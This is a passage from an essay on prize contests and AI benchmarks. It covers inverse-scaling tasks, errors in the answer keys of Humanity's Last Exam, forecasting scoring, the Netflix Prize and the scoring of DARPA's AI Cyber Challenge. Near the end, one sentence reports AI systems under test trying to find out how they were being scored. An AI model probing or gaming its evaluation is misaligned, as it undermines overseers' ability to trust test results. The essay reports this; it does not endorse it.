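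In the winning task Resisting Correction, by Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly. The prompt gives the instruction and a few examples, then a sentence with something odd in it, such as "prios" where a writer would normally put "priors". The model's copy breaks off just before that word, and the organisers compare the probabilities it gives to the two spellings:

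loss = −ln [*P*(prios) / (*P*(prios) + *P*(priors))].

A lower loss is better. Suppose a small model gives "prios" a probability of 6 per cent and "priors" 2 per cent. Its loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If a larger model, which is better at English spelling, reverses those figures, its loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. In the real results, likewise, small models usually copied the mistake and larger ones corrected it more often.

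McKenzie and colleagues sorted the eleven tasks by four likely causes:

- In four tasks, including this one, a pattern the model has memorised overrides its instructions.
- In one task, the model seems to imitate bad reasoning in its training text. It has to conclude "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q".
- In four tasks, the model does an easier task than the one it was set. One of them adds "not" to ordinary questions, and a model that overlooks the word answers the original question.
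- In two tasks, the examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In one, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking at the stated odds, after seeing only examples in which every good bet also happened to win.

The organisers proposed these causes after they had seen the results, so the contest itself doesn't test them.

### Trends that reversed

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with model size at first but rose again in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend on every task became U-shaped or flat. A U-shaped trend could arise on the negated questions if small models guess, medium-sized ones ignore the "not", and large ones take it into account.

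Performance could also improve with model size and then decline, as it did on a task where the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions that appear later. Neither improvement nor decline could therefore be reliably expected to continue in the next generation of models.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. It counts a decline only if accuracy falls by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The effect did not appear on standard arithmetic tests and hardly appeared on the prize-winning tasks, so the researchers built five main tasks to look for it. They infer that extra training and extra reasoning lead to different failures. That seems likely, though nobody had chosen the prize-winning tasks with long reasoning in mind.

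### Questions that stumped the models

By late 2024, leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI set out to build a harder exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly researchers, professors and holders of graduate degrees.

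A question went through three stages:

1. The contributor submitted it with a short, checkable answer and an explanation.
2. Software put it to four leading models, or to six if it had no picture. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, in case it had guessed.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the question and suggested improvements. The organisers and a group of selected reviewers then chose from the best.

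Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep another set private.

Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is very little for a question that requires graduate training, so reviewers must have accepted many answers mainly on the contributor's word. After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, this scheme ran until 21 March 2025, and the organisers finalised the questions on 3 April.

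### How the filter collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter accepts both. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5 per cent have a wrong key. The models miss 20 per cent of the 950 sound questions, which is 190, and all 50 of the faulty ones. The filter then accepts 240 questions, and 50/240, or 21 per cent, are faulty. In general,

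faulty share after the filter = faulty share before × share of faulty questions that pass / share of all questions that pass.

Better models make the problem worse, because fewer sound questions pass:

| Share of sound questions the models miss | Sound questions accepted | Faulty questions accepted | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 5% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |
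| 1% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

About 19 per cent of the attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam reached the reviewers. If 5 per cent of all attempts had wrong answer keys and every one of those passed, 27 per cent of the questions that reached the reviewers would have been faulty. This is a rough guide, because some attempts were presumably revisions of the same question. Revision could also add errors, because a contributor who keeps changing a question until the models fail may stop at a version that contains a mistake.

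In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. The original label was wrong for 11.1 per cent of all the photographs, but for 61 per cent of the 1,892 that all 66 image classifiers in one group got wrong. These figures imply that a mislabelled photograph was about twelve times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be among those that every classifier got wrong. Only 11 per cent of the 1,892 were pictures a test designer would want, with one correctly labelled object and nothing that any classifier could name.

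The same thing happens with questions about pictures. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) examined 100 apparent failures of a model that answers such questions and found 45 real errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases.

Careful checking afterwards can remove the faulty items. ImageNet-A also started from photographs that a classifier had failed on, but people then kept only the clear ones. In a check for Guo, one annotator found an error rate of about 10 per cent in ImageNet-A, no worse than ImageNet's. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had a harder job, because checking a claim about organic chemistry takes far longer than recognising a dog in a photograph.

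### How many keys are wrong?

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that develops AI for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The audit combined human review with AI analysis of the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 per cent of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

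The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18 per cent. The figure would have been 25 per cent if they had counted every question on which at least one reviewer disagreed, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They estimate a rate of 15.4 per cent for the whole public exam, based on a sample of 200 questions, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be from about 10 to 20 per cent.

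Phan and colleagues explain that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter, which is a good reason to use several reviewers. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard for anyone else to verify. That may excuse the reviewers, but it makes those answers less suitable for an exam key. The procedure also let contributors, who had an interest in keeping their questions, reply to objections.

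Later checks suggest the problem is at least as large as the organisers admit. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as released, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. Some revisions dealt with the explanation or the formatting, so the three-quarters of questions that were revised or classed as uncertain did not all have faulty answer keys. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and they gained 30 to 40 points on items where the question or answer had been wrong. If those items account for the whole gain and both versions contain the same questions, about 18 to 33 per cent of the originals had such an error. The team used models to help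 check and repair the questions, which could have tilted some revisions towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

Experts also disagree about the source of errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), reviewers attributed disputed results from Humanity's Last Exam and three other physics collections to errors by the benchmark, the automatic grader or the model. When two people reviewed the same question, they agreed 71 per cent of the time.

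### What the scores mean

At the exam's release, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 and OpenAI's o1 8.0. All three had been used to filter the questions, so the exam consisted largely of questions they had already failed. They scored above zero because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, which is the luckiest-entry effect in reverse. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the filter, scored 13.4 per cent on the questions without pictures. Some of its lead may come from the selection, but xAI's Grok 2 was also outside the filter and scored only 3.0.

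Phan and colleagues expected such low scores to be temporary and thought models might pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. By September 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* had reported in its subtitle the "near-saturation" of leading physics benchmarks after expert re-grading.

Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If 15 per cent of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85 per cent. It could score higher only by reproducing those errors, perhaps because they were in its training data. The organisers plan to keep correcting and replacing questions in a separate version, HLE-Rolling.

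### From a failure to a failure rate

Once people have checked the answer, a collected failure is good evidence that a particular model has a weakness on a particular prompt. One reliable case is enough to refute the claim that larger models are always better. The Resisting Correction task is stronger evidence than a single odd reply because it has 7,344 examples and a plausible explanation for why larger models fail.

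How often a model fails in general is a different quantity:

overall failure rate = sum over kinds of request (share of requests of that kind × failure rate on that kind).

The contests provide information about how often models fail on a few kinds of request, but none about how often people make those requests. If one request in 10,000 asks a model to copy a misspelled sentence, and the model gets half of these wrong, these failures add only 0.005 percentage points to its overall failure rate. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rejects deliberately searching for failures because the questions found this way generally don't match the unusual cases that arise in real use. It makes an exception for users who are trying to make the model fail. An attacker who knows one reliable trick can use it every time, so a weakness that ordinary users rarely encounter can still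 be serious.

We also can't use the eleven winners among 99 entries to estimate how often larger models do worse. Entrants had to show results on GPT-3, so they had reason to discard tasks on which larger models did better. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses five ordinary benchmarks instead and finds that larger models did worse on 115 of 1,485 problems, or 7.7 per cent. Some of those cases may be due to chance, but the figure has a known denominator.

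The models look much more capable when judged by all the attempts to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam than by the finished exam. About four in five attempts failed to produce a question that passed the filter, mostly, it seems, because at least one model answered correctly. Even this share isn't a general success rate, since the contributors were trying to write questions that the models would fail.

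## Why do entrants pursue the rule rather than the aim?

An entrant wins by satisfying the scoring rule, whether or not that serves the sponsor's aim. Joseph Weintraub exploited this deliberately when he chose whimsical conversation, but entrants who are not looking for loopholes face the same pressure to satisfy the rule. Economists have studied this pressure mostly in ordinary jobs, where an employer can measure only some parts of the work.

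### Paying for one quality out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. Factory workers on piece rates can likewise raise output by letting quality slip or wearing out the machines. Pay for one task therefore affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

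A small example shows how this can hurt a sponsor. Suppose a contest scores a program's accuracy but not how easy it is to run, and that the sponsor needs both:

value to the sponsor = weeks spent on accuracy × weeks spent on ease of use.

Without a prize, a programmer spends five weeks on a program's accuracy and five on the rest of it. If the program's value is the product of the two, it is 5 × 5 = 25. With a prize for accuracy, the programmer works for twenty weeks but spends nineteen of them on accuracy. The value falls to 19 × 1 = 19, so the sponsor gets a less useful program from twice as much work.

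The loss comes from multiplying the two qualities. If the sponsor could add them instead, the value would rise from 10 to 20 and the prize would be a good idea. A sponsor therefore needs to know whether it can do without the unscored quality or supply it later.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the reward for a measurable task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure. A fixed wage may even be best if people will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Contest sponsors can rarely pay every entrant a wage, although Amazon's research grants to its Alexa Prize teams partly served that purpose.

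Another of their remedies is to give one worker the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. A sponsor can try this by holding a contest for accuracy and asking its own engineers to make the winning program usable. This works only if the engineers can add usability afterwards.

### Why a worse method can be a better bet

Paying only the winner also changes how much risk entrants take. Suppose that winning a contest takes about 78 points, that scores follow a bell curve, and that an entrant can choose between two methods:

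| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 72 | 1 | About 1 in a billion |
| Risky | 68 | 8 | About 1 in 10 |

An entrant who earns nothing for second place should choose the risky method, even though it scores four points lower on average than the steady one. If the sponsor paid for each point, entrants would choose the steady method.

The winning score also depends on what the other entrants choose. If ten entrants all use the steady method, the best of them typically scores about 73.5, and each wins one time in ten. An entrant who switches to the risky method will win about one time in four. Once the others have switched too, the typical winning score is about 80, and an entrant using the steady method has almost no chance of winning.

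Whether the sponsor should mind depends on the source of the variation. If the risky method sometimes produces a much better program, the sponsor gets one worth 80 points instead of 73.5. If the variation is only luck on the day of the contest, the winning program is worth 68 points, and the sponsor would have been better off with a steady one.

### Forecasting contests

Luck is especially hard to remove from forecasting, because a good forecaster gives a probability and the event then either happens or doesn't. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, examine the usual kind of contest. The organisers count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, score each forecast by its squared distance from that number, and name the entrant with the lowest total the winner.

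Suppose 100 forecasters all know that each of three unrelated events has a 60 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who reports this honestly has an expected penalty of 0.24 per event, while one who claims to be certain that each will happen has an expected penalty of 0.40. But if the other 99 are honest, the forecaster who exaggerates wins with a perfect score whenever all three events happen, which is 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). If all 100 were honest, each would have a one per cent chance of winning.

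Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the contest format isn't the cause. If organisers could score forecasts against the true probabilities, nobody would gain by being the only one to misreport. The proof assumes, among other things, that forecasters' errors are independent and symmetrical around the truth. They also prove that the best forecaster is more likely to win when forecasts are scored against something closer to the truth.

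Organisers don't know the true probabilities, so the proposed remedy, WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), estimates them from the other entries. To score one person's forecast on one question, the organisers:

1. set aside that person's forecasts and that question;
2. rank everyone else by accuracy on the remaining questions;
3. average the forecasts that the most accurate people gave on the question (the top 5 per cent or so worked well in tests);
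4. score the forecast by its squared distance from this average.

In one of the paper's examples, an event with a 5 per cent chance happens anyway. A competitor who forecast 6 per cent would get a penalty of 0.88 under the usual rule. If the most accurate competitors' forecasts averaged 4 per cent, the penalty under WOMAC would be 0.0004.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored every forecaster under both rules, and compared the scores with accuracy on ten other questions. The WOMAC scores predicted this accuracy better in both tournaments.

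This is good evidence that WOMAC identifies skill with fewer questions. It isn't evidence that WOMAC makes forecasters more honest, because they did not know about it and the proof about honesty covers scoring against the truth rather than an estimate.

Entrants might try to guess what their rivals will say, but Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this guess should be close to the best guess about the event, because the real outcomes determine which rivals count. That seems right for most entrants. But an entrant who knows something that no other good forecaster knows will be far from their average, and will lose points for a correct forecast.

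Earlier proposals added lotteries to the scoring so that entrants would do best by forecasting honestly. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, no meaningful contest has used these lotteries, partly because organisers want the same forecasts always to produce the same winner. WOMAC would not help much with mathematics problems or ARC puzzles, because their answers are not in doubt and the luck comes from the small number of problems and from random choices within the programs.

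### A million dollars for a tenth of a star

In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could cut the error of its rating predictor, Cinematch, by 10 per cent. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) describes the data, about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to about 18,000 films. Entrants had to predict about 3 million further ratings that Netflix withheld. The score was the root mean squared error:

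RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²).

If a program is off by half a star on three films and by two stars on a fourth, the average squared error is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 4)/4, or about 1.19, and its square root, the RMSE, is 1.09. Squaring makes the one large error count far more than the three small ones.

Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize* gives an error of 1.054 for simply predicting each film's average rating. Cinematch's error on the part of the data that decided the prize was 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572. Winning therefore required reducing the error by less than a tenth of a star.

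While the contest was running, Slee (2007) asked how much such an improvement would help the average customer. Customers want a film they will enjoy, and an accurate predicted rating is only a means to that. A program can lower its RMSE by predicting more exactly how much somebody will dislike a film, which is little use if Netflix would never have recommended that film.

### Why entrants blended hundreds of models

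One of the most successful methods, matrix factorisation, gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers. It predicts that

rating = usual level for that film and customer + *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + …,

where the *f*s belong to the film and the *c*s to the customer. The program chooses the numbers that best fit the known ratings. One of them might turn out to separate action films from romances, although nobody has told the program about either.

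Entrants went further by blending the predictions of many different models. According to a comment on FlowingData (2012), the winning entry blended over 800. As with the votes in the AI Mathematical Olympiad contests, each extra model helps less when the errors are correlated. For illustration, suppose each model has an error of 0.90 and the average correlation between their errors is 0.9. A simple average of their predictions then has an error of 0.877 with two models, 0.859 with ten, 0.8543 with 100 and 0.8539 with 800. Real entrants weighted their models instead of averaging them equally. Still, an engineer building a product would surely leave out the last 700 models, while in the contest they could be worth $1 million, because the winner beat the target by 0.0005.

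Progress slowed as a result. Entrants had improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5 per cent within 18 months, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, but they needed over a year more to reach the prize's target.

Blending also gave rival teams a reason to merge, since their models made different mistakes. Bell (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, recalls that the teams in fifth and sixth place combined and jumped to second. His own team then submitted its best work, which it had been saving "for a rainy day", but two other rivals merged and tied with it. Holding back a good result makes sense in a contest, but it delays others who could learn from it.

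### Twenty minutes

In June 2009 an alliance called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed 10 per cent improvement, which gave everybody else 30 days to beat it. Most of the other leading teams combined as The Ensemble. Gizmodo reports that in the last two days The Ensemble took the lead on the public leaderboard with an improvement of 10.09 per cent, BellKor matched it, and The Ensemble reached 10.10 per cent four minutes before the deadline.

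Netflix scored the public leaderboard on half of the withheld ratings and kept the other half hidden to decide the prize. The New York Times reports that a BellKor member was already claiming a better score on the hidden half while The Ensemble still led the public leaderboard. According to Fortune (2009), both teams had an error of 0.8567 on the hidden half, so the earlier entry, from BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won. Netflix's announcement, quoted in *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009), puts the improvement at 10.06 per cent.

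Fortune reports that BellKor submitted its entry 24 minutes before the other team, while IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reports 20 minutes. Gizmodo's account suggests that 20 is right, and that BellKor submitted its entry 24 minutes before the deadline. The order of submission is not evidence that either program predicted ratings better than the other.

### What Netflix used

Netflix adopted two methods from the entry that won the contest's first annual progress prize, worth $50,000. They were matrix factorisation and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Engadget reports that the company never implemented the solution that won the million-dollar prize, because the potential gains were too small to justify the engineering work.

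The figures support that decision, since the two early methods together had an error of about 0.88, three-quarters of the way from Cinematch to the target. Netflix had to adapt even these methods, because the contest used a fixed set of ratings, while Netflix had billions by then and customers kept adding more. Many customers had also begun to stream films, so Netflix could learn from what they watched.

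My multiplication example is too pessimistic about Netflix, because the company could take the useful parts of the entries and leave the rest. Its progress prizes helped by rewarding good methods before the final round of blending. Reed Hastings, Netflix's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had got much more than its money's worth. Tom Conrad of the internet radio company Pandora told IEEE Spectrum that Pandora had used some of the ideas too.

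Any harm to the wider field is harder to judge. John Riedl, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, worried in Communications of the ACM that the prize had focused too much attention on algorithms and too little on interfaces, where he expected the real progress. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applied to a whole research community, though nobody knows what the entrants would otherwise have worked on.

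### The sequel Netflix cancelled

Netflix announced a second contest in September 2009, for predicting the tastes of customers who rarely rate films. Digital Trends reports that entrants would have relied on demographic information and on how customers behaved on the site. This time there was no accuracy target, and Netflix would award $500,000 to the leader after six months and another $500,000 to the leader after eighteen months.

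For the first contest, Netflix replaced customers' names with numbers. But Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas, showed that this was weak protection. If they knew eight of a customer's ratings, two of which could be wrong, and the dates of those ratings to within two weeks, they could identify the customer's record 99 per cent of the time. They also matched two records to people who had reviewed films publicly under their own names or pseudonyms.

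A person's viewing history can suggest their politics or sexuality, and ages and postcodes would have made customers still easier to identify. Customers sued in December 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, also raised concerns. Netflix cancelled the sequel in March 2010. The risk to customers did not affect any entrant's RMSE, so the contest gave entrants no reason to consider it.

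### DARPA changes its rules

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. A semifinal in 2024 gave the organisers a chance to correct their rules before the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. Many of them were on the winning team, and others were organisers or members of rival teams.

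Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final in August 2025. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on real software containing 63 known flaws. The organisers had written most of these flaws themselves so that no model could have seen them in training.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
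| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether an automated warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers based these weights on how much work a submission would save a software developer. A repair saves more than a proof that something is broken, and a wrong link between two findings can waste a lot of time. Submissions other than bundles earned full points at the start and half at the deadline.

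Inaccurate teams also lost part of their total on each piece of software. If a share *r* of a team's submissions was correct, the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

A team that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent.

In the semifinal, a team had to trigger a flaw itself before its patch could count, so a system that was good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them earned little for its repairs. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team, which meant a team could score for repairing a flaw that only its rivals had triggered. This probably also made superficial patches riskier, because a patch that blocked one team's input might fail to block another's.

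Teams in the semifinal also had to do a lot of engineering to adapt their systems to each piece of software, so the organisers used OSS-Fuzz, an existing Google framework for testing open-source programs, in the final. Three unscored practice rounds gave everybody a chance to find further faults.

### What the teams built

Three finalists, Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, wrote software that tried to repair suspected flaws even when it could not trigger them. Wrong patches lowered a team's accuracy, so all three limited these attempts and delayed them. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline.

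Teams fitted other choices to the scoring just as closely. All seven submitted triggering inputs as soon as they had them, because a correct duplicate lowered their score very little. Four worked out the smallest set of patches that would cover everything they had found. The top two teams, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, called a warning correct only if they had triggered the flaw, and otherwise gave no verdict. They therefore earned no points for recognising false warnings, but a prompt patch was worth six times as much as a prompt verdict.

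Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, so Theori's aggressive submissions cost it $1.5 million. Prizes for several places and penalties for errors both make gambling less attractive than it is when only the winner is paid.

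Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to reliability. One piece of software produced about a terabyte of files, which may have crashed two of the systems, and Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. They estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept working. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about who had the best methods for finding flaws. But DARPA wanted systems that people could use, so it was right to reward reliability.

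Patches are harder to score accurately. In later experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two general repair programs. Experts rejected 38 per cent of one program's patches and 46 per cent of the other's, counting only patches that had passed every automatic test. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. About four in five patches from the two leading finalists were correct. Expert review may become more important, since several reports in 2026 describe AI systems under test trying to find out how they were being scored.

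The finalists also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted or known about, and patched 12 of them. This is good evidence that the rules rewarded something useful. As with Netflix, though, ease of use earned no points. The systems ran on large groups of rented computers and cost hundreds of dollars per task, far too much for a volunteer who maintains a small program. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with tight limits on resources.

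### Who stays away

An organisation has a financial reason to enter a contest if

chance of winning × value of winning + useful by-products > cost of entering + value of any secrets it must reveal.

A company with a one-in-four chance of winning $1 million should not enter a contest if it would have to publish a method worth $5 million to its business. ARC Prize's open-source rule excluded the highest-scoring entry of 2024, but companies that decide not to enter leave no score, so their absence goes unnoticed.

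The largest AI companies took part in the Cyber Challenge mainly as suppliers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked with DARPA, and about 94 per cent of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The results show what independent teams could do with those companies' models in 2025. The companies might have done more with their own staff and unreleased models.

The incentives also discouraged work on open-weight models. Two teams further trained an open-weight model for the contest, but only one team used theirs in the final. Training was expensive and might not have worked, so a commercial model was a safer choice. Zhang and colleagues also propose a separate track for open models.

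Some researchers stay away because the contest doesn't score what they study. A better way to browse films would not have lowered an RMSE, however much customers liked it. Employers also have reasons to discourage entry. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a firm should restrict outside work most tightly when its employees' main work is hard to measure. Basic research is hard to measure, and a contest with a clear score and a large cash prize is a distraction from it.

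A company may think differently when the contest overlaps with its own interests. Bell and his colleague Chris Volinsky worked on the Netflix Prize during their paid hours at AT&T, and Fortune reports that AT&T received part of the winnings.

Luck can also keep good entrants away. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that strong competitors are more willing to take part when they have a fair chance of winning. Someone with the steady 72-point program has almost no chance once the others start gambling, and may sensibly decide not to enter.
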